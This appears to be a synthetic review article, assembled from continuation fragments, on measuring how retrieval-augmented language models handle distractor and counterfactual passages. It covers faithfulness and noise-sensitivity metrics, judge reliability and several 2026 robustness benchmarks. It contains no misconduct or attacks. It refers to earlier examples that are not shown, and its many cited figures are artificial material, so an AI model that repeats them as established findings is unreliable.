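In the formulas, A is the reference answer, g is a claim in A, M is the system's answer, c is a claim in M, and n is the number of claims in M. P is the set of retrieved passages, each either relevant or irrelevant. The symbol ∈ means that a text supports a claim.

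$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{|\{c : c \in P\}|}{n}$$

$$\text{relevant noise sensitivity} = \frac{|\{c : c \notin A,\; c \in P_{\text{rel}}\}|}{n}$$

$$\text{irrelevant noise sensitivity} = \frac{|\{c : c \notin A,\; c \in P_{\text{irr}}\}|}{n}$$

$$\text{hallucination} = \frac{|\{c : c \notin A,\; c \notin P\}|}{n}$$

$$\text{self-knowledge} = \frac{|\{c : c \in A,\; c \notin P\}|}{n}$$

$$\text{context utilization} = \frac{|\{g : g \in P,\; g \in M\}|}{|\{g : g \in P\}|}$$

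The passages support three of the five claims, so faithfulness is 0.6. Hallucination, self-knowledge and the two noise sensitivities are each 0.2. Context utilization is 0.5, because the passages support two of the reference claims (the film and the songwriter) and the answer includes only the film.

Faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge always add up to 1. The share of correct claims, the two noise sensitivities and hallucination also add up to 1, unless a relevant and an irrelevant passage both support the same wrong claim, which the formulas then count twice.

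### Faithful and wrong

Faithfulness does not use the reference answer, so a model can score perfectly by repeating a distractor. In the experiment by Amiraz and colleagues, Falcon-3-3B wrongly answered "Smokey and the Bandit II", although the gold passage was in the prompt. Read together with the question, that answer is a single claim. If the checker accepts the distractor as support for it, faithfulness and irrelevant noise sensitivity are both 1.

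The real distractor, however, describes the link to *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. A strict checker would find no supporting passage and classify the claim as a hallucination.

| Answer and check | Faithfulness | Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Hallucination | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Smokey and the Bandit II*, lenient checker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Smokey and the Bandit II*, strict checker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
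| *Honeysuckle Rose* from memory, distractor only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This problem affects good distractors in general. If a model mistakes September 2007, the date of later *One Piece* episodes, for the date the show first aired on Cartoon Network, the passage has misled it but does not support its claim. Noise sensitivity works best on passages that state a wrong answer outright, which are usually counterfactual, and it can miss errors that come from misreading a true passage. A tester should therefore also compare the hallucination rate in the gold-only and mixed conditions. If the rate rises when distractors are present, some of the claims counted as hallucinations probably come from them.

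A low faithfulness score can also mean more than one thing. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compared several systems on scientific questions. GPT-5.5 generally had the highest leaderboard scores, but its citation faithfulness was 0.417, compared with 0.758 for a pipeline that corrects its citations and abstains when the passages lack the answer. The paper concludes that the frontier models answered mostly from memory. Faithfulness doesn't measure whether those unsupported claims were correct, which is why RAGChecker separates self-knowledge from hallucination.

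A high score does not always reflect careful reading. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), Llama models trained with a sentence-level reward copied more than the base model on every question set. Adding a penalty for copying mostly made the answers shorter, at 56% to 89% of the base model's length.

Tools also define faithfulness differently. RAGChecker and Ragas count the claims that the passages support, while another evaluation library, DeepEval, looks for claims that contradict them. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, DeepEval gave answers written without passages a faithfulness of 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict. This was higher than the 0.893 to 0.902 for answers written with retrieval. RAGChecker's formula would give the answers written without passages a score of 0.

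### True statements that count as noise

Ragas took its noise sensitivity metric from RAGChecker. The Ragas documentation page *Noise Sensitivity* uses the example of a question about what the Life Insurance Corporation of India (LIC) is known for. The system's answer makes three claims: LIC is the largest insurance company in India, it is known for its vast portfolio of investments, and it contributes to the country's financial stability. The reference answer covers only the first two. One of the retrieved passages mentions financial stability, but Ragas still counts the third claim as incorrect, so the score is 1/3.

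The model took the claim about financial stability from a relevant passage, and nothing in the reference answer contradicts it, so it is not an error in any ordinary sense. The same is true of the chart position in the Willie Nelson example. A short reference answer therefore raises the noise sensitivity of any model that adds detail.

The formula on the page has a separate fault:

$$\text{noise sensitivity (relevant)} = \frac{\text{incorrect claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

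The printed formula leaves out the condition that a relevant passage must support the incorrect claim. The page's text includes this condition, and the software evidently applies it, because the same answer scores 0 when the user switches the metric to irrelevant passages. The printed formula would give 1/3 in both modes. For the five-claim answer about Nelson's song, it would give 3/5 instead of 1/5, because it also counts the claim from the distractor and the invented Academy Award. A tester who wrote code from the printed formula would measure the share of incorrect claims, whatever their source.

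Fuller reference answers reduce the first problem. A checker could also separate claims that contradict the reference answer from claims that only add to it. The easiest remedy is to compute noise sensitivity in the gold-only condition, since extra details from the gold passage will also raise the score there. The increase from gold-only to mixed is a better estimate of the distractors' effect.

### Results for eight systems

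Ru and colleagues tested RAGChecker on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. They paired two retrievers, BM25 (word matching) and the stronger embedding model E5-Mistral, with four generators, and gave each generator the top 20 passages, each 300 tokens long. The table shows each generator's scores in percent, with BM25 first and E5-Mistral second.

| Generator | Faithfulness | Relevant noise sensitivity | Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Context utilization |
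|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.9 → 92.9 | 26.2 → 28.9 | 4.1 → 3.5 | 61.4 → 60.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.4 → 92.7 | 31.3 → 33.5 | 6.1 → 5.5 | 54.9 → 55.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.2 → 95.9 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 5.3 → 4.3 | 56.2 → 57.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 92.0 → 95.2 | 34.3 → 36.5 | 5.8 → 5.1 | 54.9 → 55.2 |

Relevant noise sensitivity was five to eight times as high as irrelevant noise sensitivity. Only 52% of BM25's passages and 62% of E5-Mistral's were relevant, so the number of passages of each kind does not explain the gap. Ru and colleagues conclude that a generator relies on a relevant passage as a whole and makes little use of an irrelevant one.

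That may be partly right, but the LIC example suggests another explanation. A relevant passage contains many true details about the subject that the reference answer may omit, and each one the model repeats counts as noise. GPT-4 wrote many of the reference answers by expanding short answers using only the information provided, so omissions are likely. The same version of GPT-4 was also one of the four generators, which may have helped its scores.

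The better retriever improved every generator's overall F1 by 2.4 to 3.9 points and raised faithfulness, but the sum of the two noise sensitivities also rose slightly. A more explicit prompt had a similarly mixed effect in a smaller experiment with three systems and three subject areas, where the researchers asked for greater faithfulness, fuller use of the passages and less sensitivity to noise. Faithfulness rose from 92.2% to 93.6% and context utilization from 59.2% to 63.7%, but noise sensitivity also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%. A generator that repeats more of its passages will also repeat more of their errors and side details.

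### Which passages the model uses

Claim checking infers a claim's source from its content, so it works poorly when several passages say the same thing. In *RaCoT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a more direct measure called the distractor citation rate, the share of answers that explicitly rely on a distractor. They took the retrieved results for PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, and added passages that shared words with the question but not its meaning.

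RaCoT is a method for reducing distraction. A model writes a similar question with a different answer, then notes how the two questions differ. The system uses the new question and the note to guide the search and the answer. For the Nelson question, the contrasting question might be "Which film features 'Always on My Mind'?" RaCoT's distractor citation rate was 18% on PopQA, where its accuracy fell by 8.7 points, and 24% on TriviaQA, where its accuracy fell by 11.4 points. Other methods had distractor citation rates of up to 57%, and some lost about 20 points of accuracy.

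The paper's main text does not explain how the researchers decided that an answer relied on a distractor. Using a judge, word overlap or the model's own citations could give different rates, and an answer that mentions a distractor only to reject it is hard to classify. RaCoT discards passages with a relevance score of 0.7 or lower before it writes the answer, so some distractors may never have reached its generator. The low rate is good evidence about the whole system but weaker evidence that the generator can ignore a distractor in its prompt.

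Human experts can judge the citations instead. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts labeled the passages retrieved for 200 medical questions and the references that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B gave in their answers. Each model received 16 passages per question.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant share of the retrieved passages that the model cited | 41.3% | 43.0% |
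| Share of the relevant retrieved passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Factual statements among those citing a relevant passage | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Factual statements among those citing an irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.3% |

The figures in the first row are low, but they are about twice what random choice would give, since only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant. For 31% of the questions, the retriever found no relevant passage, so any retrieved passage a model cited was irrelevant. The second row measures selection better because it covers only evidence that the model had. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B cited about a quarter of the relevant passages it received.

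Llama's statements were also less often factual when they cited an irrelevant passage. The passages may not have caused these errors, since a hard question could lead to both worse search results and worse answers.

### Asking for the ID of the evidence

A tester who controls the passages can number them and require the model to return the number of the one it used. The check is then an exact match and needs no judge. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* with 300 short records, one of which held the answer. The questions were about characters from well-known fantasy novels, such as the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle. The model had to return the answer and the record's ID.

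The 299 other records came in four versions, all padded to similar lengths. Evidence recall is the share of replies that gave the right ID.

| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4: accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4: evidence recall | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other kinds of fact from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
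| The same sentence about a different character's castle | 88.9% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 100% |
| The same sentence about a character with the same surname | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |

The researchers point out that the four versions do not form a single scale of rising similarity. Records about characters who shared a surname had the names most similar to the correct one, yet they did less harm than records about unrelated characters. The first name may still have been enough to tell the Baratheons apart, but the researchers did not test this.

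Only Claude's 11-point drop is statistically significant, and it amounts to four wrong answers out of 36. The analysis excludes the 35% or so of Claude's calls that failed, so the remaining questions may not be typical. A third model, Gemma 3 (12B), completed only 4% of its calls, too few to support a conclusion.

GPT-4.1's results show why it is useful to score the ID separately. The model made three errors in 240 calls and gave the right ID in all three, so it had found the record and then extracted the wrong answer. Accuracy alone would have suggested that it chose the wrong record. But three errors are too few to establish a pattern. The novels are also famous, so a model could recall the castle and then look up the matching record. A correct ID therefore shows that the model can locate the evidence, but doesn't show that its answer depended on it.

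Another test in the same paper is probably weaker evidence about distractors than it looks. The researchers hid a sentence giving a secret code among 50 others, then replaced some of those with counterfactual decoys that had the same wording but a different number. A small model's accuracy was 100% with no decoys, 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a few confusable decoys cause most of the drop in accuracy. However, if only the number differs, nothing in the prompt identifies the right code, so the question has no single supported answer. Guessing among the candidates would give 50%, 33% and 17%, and the results are close to that given only 15 trials per setting.

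### Agreement with human evaluators

Ru and colleagues compared RAGChecker with human preferences on 280 pairs of answers, one for each combination of ten subject areas and 28 pairings of the eight systems. Two annotators rated each pair on a five-step scale for correctness, completeness and overall quality. The researchers correlated these preferences with the difference between the two answers' scores on each metric.

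| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Ragas answer similarity | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the two annotators | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

RAGChecker's agreement with the annotators came closest to their agreement with each other. Its figures are for the overall scores, which compare an answer's claims with the reference answer's, so they do not validate noise sensitivity or the other generator metrics. The comparison may also favour metrics that use the reference answer, because the annotators saw GPT-4 critiques that compared each response with the reference answer.

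The annotators judged whether answers were correct and complete, and an answer copied from a distractor is faithful without being either, so the near-zero correlation for faithfulness does not mean that the metric is broken. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) found the same pattern in a company system that answers questions in French about telecommunications. Two evaluators scored the answers to 96 questions from 1 to 5, and their scores correlated at 0.85. Faithfulness and hallucination metrics from several libraries correlated weakly with those scores, while RAGChecker's metrics, especially recall, correlated strongly.

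Brabant warns against reading too much into the strong correlations, because the study covers only one system. A metric that measured how easy each question was would also correlate with the evaluators' scores but would be useless for comparing systems. RAGChecker's claim recall, which scores only the retriever, correlated at nearly 0.7 with the quality of the final answers, and Brabant suspects that it partly reflects question difficulty. Ru and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two answers to the same question. Neither study tested noise sensitivity.

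Automated faithfulness scores agree better with people who judge faithfulness itself. For *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, the LASAGNA study, two experts scored 50 answers by how well the passages supported them. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at least 0.77 with Ragas. In three experiments, the *ragR* version of the metric agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of faithfulness judgments. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.59 on 100 answers, but its annotators gave an average of 4.78 out of 5, so there was little variation for the automated judge to match.

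A metric can also agree with most hand labels without separating supported answers from unsupported ones. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used Ragas faithfulness to find answers with at least one unsupported claim, and it agreed with the hand labels on 15 of 20. But Ragas scored every answer below 1, so it also flagged the five that had no unsupported claims. In a distractor test, a metric like this would flag fully supported answers in the gold-only condition, leaving less room to detect an increase in the mixed condition.

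Scores also depend on the judge. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge in the same study, the rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 for a Llama model's. The rise may be larger for Haiku's answers because Haiku was lenient toward its own writing, but Haiku and the Llama model also write differently, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

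Even the same judge's verdicts may change over time. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) reran its faithfulness judges on identical inputs after eleven weeks, and GPT-4.1 agreed with its own earlier verdicts no better than chance. A tester who scores the gold-only condition one month and the mixed condition a few months later could mistake a change in the judge for an effect of the distractors. Scoring both conditions in the same session, with a small hand-labelled sample each time, would reveal such a change.

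## What recent tests find and why they disagree

In tests from 2026, reported losses from unhelpful text range from about one point to 80%. Much of that range comes from how researchers built and scored the tests, and less from differences between models.

*Lost in the Noise* introduces NoisyBench, which covers 11 existing datasets. Three involve retrieval, three reasoning, three alignment (such as whether a model relies on social stereotypes) and two tool use. Models answer each question with nothing added, with random documents, with random chat histories and with distractors. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tests five models on 700 multiple-choice questions and corrupts the documents they read. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares true passages about the wrong year, place or person with false passages about the right one. *PAGE-RAG* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026)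 adds documents to the pool from which its system selects what the generator reads. The table also includes results from Hu and colleagues, who gave models web pages on fast-changing subjects.

| Study | Added text | Model | Score without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in the Noise* | Distractors, average of 11 datasets | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 → 6.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Documents with a wrong answer, in place of the correct ones | Qwen3-32B | 100 → 29.9 |
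| Hu and colleagues | Outdated pages beside the gold evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | 70.8 → 64.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Outdated, off-target and false pages beside the gold evidence, web addresses hidden | GPT-5.4-mini | 70.8 → 34.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | One distractor beside the gold passage | Average of six open-weight models | 100 → 98.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | One counterfactual passage beside the gold passage | Average of six open-weight models | 100 → 77.1 |
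| Deng and colleagues | 20 documents in the candidate pool | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9 → 65.7 (F1, HotpotQA) |

### How an average becomes an 80% drop

*Lost in the Noise* reports its largest drop in score, 80%, for an eight-billion-parameter model that scored low even without distractors. The paper attributes drops of up to 80% to state-of-the-art models, "including Gemini-2.5-Pro", but Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 38.3%. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 35.4%, DeepSeek-R1-0528 34.2% and gpt-oss-120b 30.3%.

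All of these are drops in a harmonic mean, which for 11 scores is

$$H = \frac{11}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_{11}}}$$

A single score near zero largely determines this average. With distractors, the small model's score on retail customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to 0.49. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, it falls 29%, from 80.2 to 57.0.

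The scoring rule also varies between datasets, which changes how severe the same harm appears. Most use pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right, with k set to 8 where the original benchmark did not specify one. The two tool-use datasets use pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. Suppose distractors cut the chance of success on one attempt from 50% to 20%. With eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 99.6% to 83.2%, while the chance of eight successes falls from 0.4% to practically zero.

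Which model loses more to distractors also depends on the dataset. On MultihopRAG, distractors cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4. On SealQA, a set of hard search questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 1.6 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 22.8. Hu and colleagues cite a drop of only about 1% on SealQA as a sign that NoisyBench's distractors are too easy for fast-changing subjects. That figure is close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's loss but not to that of any other large model.

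The random-document condition is a poor control for these results. According to the paper's appendix, it adds 100 documents to each question, so its losses (9.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 25.3% for DeepSeek-R1-0528) combine the effects of irrelevant content and a longer input.

Some of the baselines are unstable too. In the main results, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 scores 28.0 on MultihopRAG with distractors. In a later table comparing training methods, the untrained model scores 61.0 under the same condition, and the appendix names the same checkpoint for both. This 33-point difference is larger than most of the score drops in the benchmark.

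The studies use different baselines. Hu and colleagues measure the drop from a gold-only score, while Cao and colleagues' 2025 study of retrieval robustness compared each answer with the one the model gave without passages. This partly explains why all the models in the 2025 study scored over 80%. A prompt or token limit that lowers the baseline score can even make noise appear to help, as it did for random passages.

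### Whether the evidence is still in the prompt

The largest losses in RAGStress come from prompts that contain no gold passage. Its 14,042 questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Claude 3 Haiku rewrote each question as a short reference article that states the correct answer, then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, with four types of corruption at three levels of severity. RAGStress puts all 182,546 documents in one collection and uses a filter to control which versions the retriever can return. This gives 15 conditions: no documents, clean documents only, each of the 12 kinds of corrupted version alone, and everything together. The prompt contains the top five results and does not tell the model to trust or doubt them.

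The table shows accuracy in percent for five of these settings, with the two types of corruption averaged over severity. In "factual corruption", the article gives a plausible wrong answer. In "relevance poisoning", filler on a related subject is supposed to replace the useful content.

| Model | No documents | Clean | Relevance poisoning | Factual corruption | All versions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
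| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

The near-perfect clean scores are unsurprising, because the articles come from the test questions and the model only has to look up the answer. The small loss under relevance poisoning does not show that models can ignore distractors, although Yang and colleagues suggest that models find off-topic content easier to discard than fluent misinformation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% with the poisoned articles and 42.3% with no documents. If filler had replaced the evidence, its accuracy should have been close to 42%, so the poisoned articles must still have contained the answer or given it away.

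Factual corruption has the opposite problem. The filter removes the clean article, so the prompt contains a wrong answer to the exact question and nothing that contradicts it. To score well, a model has to reject its only source and answer from memory, which many deployed RAG systems forbid. Without documents, Qwen3-32B answers more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 (83.1% against 78.6%), but it scores 45 points lower under factual corruption. The researchers conclude that knowledge does not predict robustness. It is at least as accurate to say that Qwen3-32B follows its documents more closely, which would be an advantage if the documents were correct and its memory wrong.

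When the retriever can return any version, corrupted articles make up about 79% of the results, but every model does far better than with factual corruption alone. The gold article is often present, and many of the "corrupted" articles probably support the right answer, since the numeric-typo versions keep the correct answer label and the poisoned ones evidently reveal the answer. The ranking also changes. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 are within two points of each other under factual corruption, but DeepSeek R1 is nine points ahead when any version can be retrieved. A worst-case test of one kind of error is therefore a weak predictor of how systems compare on a collection that is only partly wrong.

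### Ignoring a passage and choosing between passages

Ignoring a distractor and choosing between contradictory passages are separate tasks, but benchmarks often group both as "noise". The model faces the second task only when the gold passage and the added passage cannot both be true.

Wang and colleagues built matched pairs to compare these tasks. One of their examples concerns the minimum wage in California on January 1, 2015. The gold passage gives the correct figure. The distractor accurately gives the figure for January 1, 2016. The counterfactual passage wrongly gives that figure for 2015. Both misleading passages support the same wrong option. The dataset has 959 such questions, each with five options, one of which is "Insufficient information".

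The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and scored each one only on the 388 to 512 questions it had answered correctly without a passage. The table shows how often, on average, the models switched to the wrong option that the passage supports.

| Passages in the prompt | Distractor | Counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
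| Gold passage first, then the misleading one | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage first, then the gold one | 1.4% | 38.1% |

With the gold passage present, the distractor barely reduced performance in either order. The counterfactual passage reduced it greatly, but only when it came first. Averaging the results for the two kinds of passage would show a moderate loss, which is too high for the distractor and too low for a counterfactual passage placed first.

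The low figures for distractors probably understate the harm they do. Each passage is a single claim that states its year, place or subject outright, and the models already knew the answers, so their memory agreed with the gold passage. Amiraz and colleagues did not limit their questions to ones the models could already answer, and they chose hard distractors that had misled a model. They found losses of 6 to 11 points with the gold passage present. One outlier also raises the average for distractors alone. OLMo-2-13B switched on 72.8% of questions, and the other five models switched on 16.4% to 26.1%.

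The models often missed the mismatch even though the passage stated it. In a separate test on 200 questions, they recognised only 62.4% of the distractors as not applying to the question. When the distractor was the only passage in the prompt, models still chose the wrong option on 20.3% of the questions for which they had judged it inapplicable.

The gap was similarly large in the trivia test by Lee and colleagues. Mistral-7B read the first five passages of each shuffled pool and answered 71.4% of questions correctly when the added passages came from other questions, but 41.6% when they supported a wrong answer. Mistral-7B also wrote the false passages, under instructions to make each one look "realistic and authoritative" and give a different but plausible answer.

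The comparison behind this 30-point gap contains few distractors in the strict sense, though people often cite this kind of evidence to show that some distractors are harder than others. The passages from other questions are close to random, because the researchers sampled them without regard to subject, and the false passages are counterfactual. A passage about the right subject that doesn't answer the question would fall somewhere between the two.

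Hu and colleagues tested that middle ground with real web pages. Their off-target pages answer a slightly different question and are often newer than the gold page, so a model can't succeed by choosing the newest page. The table shows how many points models lose from their gold-only score as the mixture becomes more misleading, while the number and length of the added pages stay roughly constant.

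| Added pages | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated only | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Outdated and off-target | 15.3 | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| The same plus false pages, web addresses visible | 27.8 | 27.1 | 29.5 |
| The same plus false pages, web addresses hidden | 36.8 | 35.4 | 35.7 |

The models' scores differ by up to seven points on pages they only have to ignore. Adding false pages to the mixture lowers all three scores by 27 to 30 points, and hiding the addresses lowers them by another six to nine. Outdated pages can belong to either task. For example, a page saying that two people are tied for the most wins is compatible with a newer page naming a sole record holder if the reader can see both dates, but contradicts it if the dates are missing.

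### When nothing marks the gold passage as more reliable

Choosing between contradictory passages has a right answer only if the model has some basis for the choice. Suppose one passage says that "On the Road Again" is in *Honeysuckle Rose* (H) and another, of equal quality, says that it is in *Smokey and the Bandit II* (S). Assume that one of the two films is correct, and that each source is independently right with probability r. The odds after reading both passages are

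$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{both})}{P(S \mid \text{both})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(S)} \times \frac{r(1-r)}{(1-r)\,r} = \frac{P(H)}{P(S)}$$

If two equally reliable passages name different films, they cancel out and the reader keeps its earlier belief. If two independent passages name *Smokey and the Bandit II* and one names *Honeysuckle Rose*, the correct film, the odds in favour of *Honeysuckle Rose* are multiplied by (1 − r)/r, where r is the probability that a passage is right. With r = 0.8 that is 1/4, so a careful reader would answer wrongly unless it already favoured *Honeysuckle Rose* by more than 4 to 1. A benchmark that scores this reader as distracted penalises sensible reasoning.

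In MisleadQA, the counterfactual passage differs from the gold passage only in the value it gives, so nothing in the text shows which is correct. The model has to rely on its memory, which it can do because the researchers kept only questions that it could answer unaided. The score therefore measures how consistently a model chooses the answer that matches its memory. That would be reasonable to measure, but the tenfold effect of passage order suggests that the models often chose the answer from whichever passage came first.

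Wang and colleagues also repeated the test with a prompt telling models to use only applicable passages, avoid outside knowledge and abstain if the passages conflict. Under that prompt, a model should abstain when given the gold and counterfactual passages together, and give the false answer when given the counterfactual passage alone. Abstention on conflicting passages rose from 1.7% to 44.5%, but right answers with the gold passage alone fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

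Real documents usually carry signs of their reliability, such as a date or a source. Hu and colleagues gave their synthetic pages suspicious web addresses, such as totally-real-news.info. GPT-5.4-mini scored 43.1% when it could see the addresses and 34.0% when it could not. Swapping the addresses of the gold and false pages lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, and swapping dates between gold and outdated pages lowered it by 7.3 points.

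The researchers conclude that models judge evidence by surface signals instead of content. That criticism seems too harsh for the fabricated pages. A language model made those pages by changing the gold evidence as little as possible, so the content offers few grounds for preferring either version, and the test was designed to reward distrusting a page with a dubious address. Two annotators checked 30 of the questions and could identify the right answer to every one, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the other questions may not have an identifiable answer.

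RAMDocs, a 2025 benchmark, handles disagreement between documents through its scoring rule. Its 500 sets of documents mix evidence about people or things that share a name with misinformation and unrelated text. According to Lee and colleagues, an answer is correct only if it includes every gold answer and none of the listed wrong ones. If a question uses a name that two people share, the model should give both answers. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguity, where several passages are true at once, but the rule doesn't give the model any reason to reject the misinformation.

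The rule also produces very low scores. With unfiltered documents, Llama-3.1-70B answered 21.6% of the questions correctly and Mistral-7B 18.2%. Four hundred of the 500 questions have more than one gold answer, but the standard prompt asked for a short one, so a model that answered correctly about one namesake usually got no credit. The prompt explains only a small part of the difficulty, because Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by just one to three points when it was asked for every answer that the documents supported. However, a correct document comes first in 476 of the 500 sets, so a model that favours the first passage, as the MisleadQA models did, would look more robust than it is.

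### Filters between the pool and the prompt

The small losses in the PAGE-RAG study come from a test of how well the system selects text. The system retrieves 20 candidates, links their sentences in a graph, scores paths through the graph and passes five units of text to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Deng and colleagues added 5, 10 or 20 documents to the pool, but the model still read five units. The table shows answer F1.

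| Question set | No added documents | +5 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.9 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 65.7 |
| MuSiQue | 56.0 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 63.2 | 57.6 | 56.3 | 55.4 |

The researchers sampled the added documents from the same corpus without selecting for similarity to the question, so many should have been easy to reject. But the first five caused at least half of the total loss on every set. The researchers report only answer scores for these runs, so it is unclear whether the added documents displaced evidence from the five units or misled the model that read them.

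Deng and colleagues describe PAGE-RAG's noisy results as stronger than common baselines or roughly comparable to them. Without added documents, ordinary retrieval with NV-Embed-v2 scored 67.8, 48.8 and 54.0 on the three sets, and PAGE-RAG led it by 3 to 9 points. With 20 added documents, PAGE-RAG scored between 2 points below and 1 point above those same baseline scores. This comparison is unfair to PAGE-RAG because the ordinary retriever did not have to search the enlarged pool, but it shows that the selection step's advantage depends on a fairly clean pool.

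Filters work better against irrelevant text than against false text. Lee and colleagues had Mistral-7B rate each passage for relevance and kept the top five. When the distractors were passages from other questions, filtering raised the share of genuine evidence in the prompt from 46% to about three-quarters, and accuracy rose from 71.4% to 78.2%. When the distractors were false passages, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 47.8%, about 30 points below the filtered result for irrelevant passages. A false passage that answers the question directly is highly relevant, so a relevance filter is unlikely to remove it.

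A filter that also considers reliability can help more. Hu and colleagues had a reasoning model check whether each page was relevant, met the question's requirements and was trustworthy. When the mixture included false pages, the filter raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% with page addresses visible and from 34.0% to 43.1% with them hidden. On the mixtures without false pages, it lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points, perhaps because it sometimes removed useful evidence. Reranking by relevance and date did not help in any of the four mixtures.

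### Longer reasoning and newer models

*Lost in the Noise* also reports that more reasoning at test time leads to worse results when distractors are present. The researchers grouped question-distractor pairs by the similarity of their embeddings. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors did not produce longer outputs, which suggests the models used the extra tokens to reason about text that looked relevant.

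This evidence does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Similar distractors could make a question harder, which could lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Giving a model the same prompts with different reasoning budgets would test this directly.

Hu and colleagues made a rough version of that comparison on 144 questions with live web search. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 44.4% to 70.1% and Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 52.8% to 64.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 50.0% to 49.3%. The search results were not identical across settings, and GPT-5.4 gained just as much without search, so the figures don't isolate resistance to distractors. Still, they make it unlikely that longer reasoning generally hurts accuracy when a model reads messy search results.

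The same study examined the two best systems' failures. For each wrong answer not caused by a faulty reference answer, the researchers reran the model with only the gold evidence. If it then succeeded, they added the other retrieved pages back. The model had trouble using the evidence, either because other pages misled it or because it misread the gold page, in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini-3.1-Pro's. Searching went wrong in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's, and a failure could count in both categories. These percentages are shares of failures, and GPT-5.4 answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so they do not mean that distraction is common. They suggest that strong models still answer some questions incorrectly after finding the evidence.

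Few controlled results exist for the strongest models. Hu and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of their fixed-context test because running it could cost nearly $900 per model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen their questions for errors but did not test either model on those questions. Among these studies, only RAGStress tests a recent frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with fixed documents, and the closest equivalent to a distractor in that test appears to contain the answer.

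## What a good score says about grounding

Suppose a system reads the *Honeysuckle Rose* passage among four distractors and names the right film. The answer is grounded if it depends on the evidence in the prompt and that evidence supports it. A correct answer shows this only if the model did not simply remember the film, the gold passage contains enough to settle the question, and the answer came from that passage. For the result to carry over to real use, the passage also has to be true and the distractors have to resemble what a live retriever returns.

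### Answers from memory

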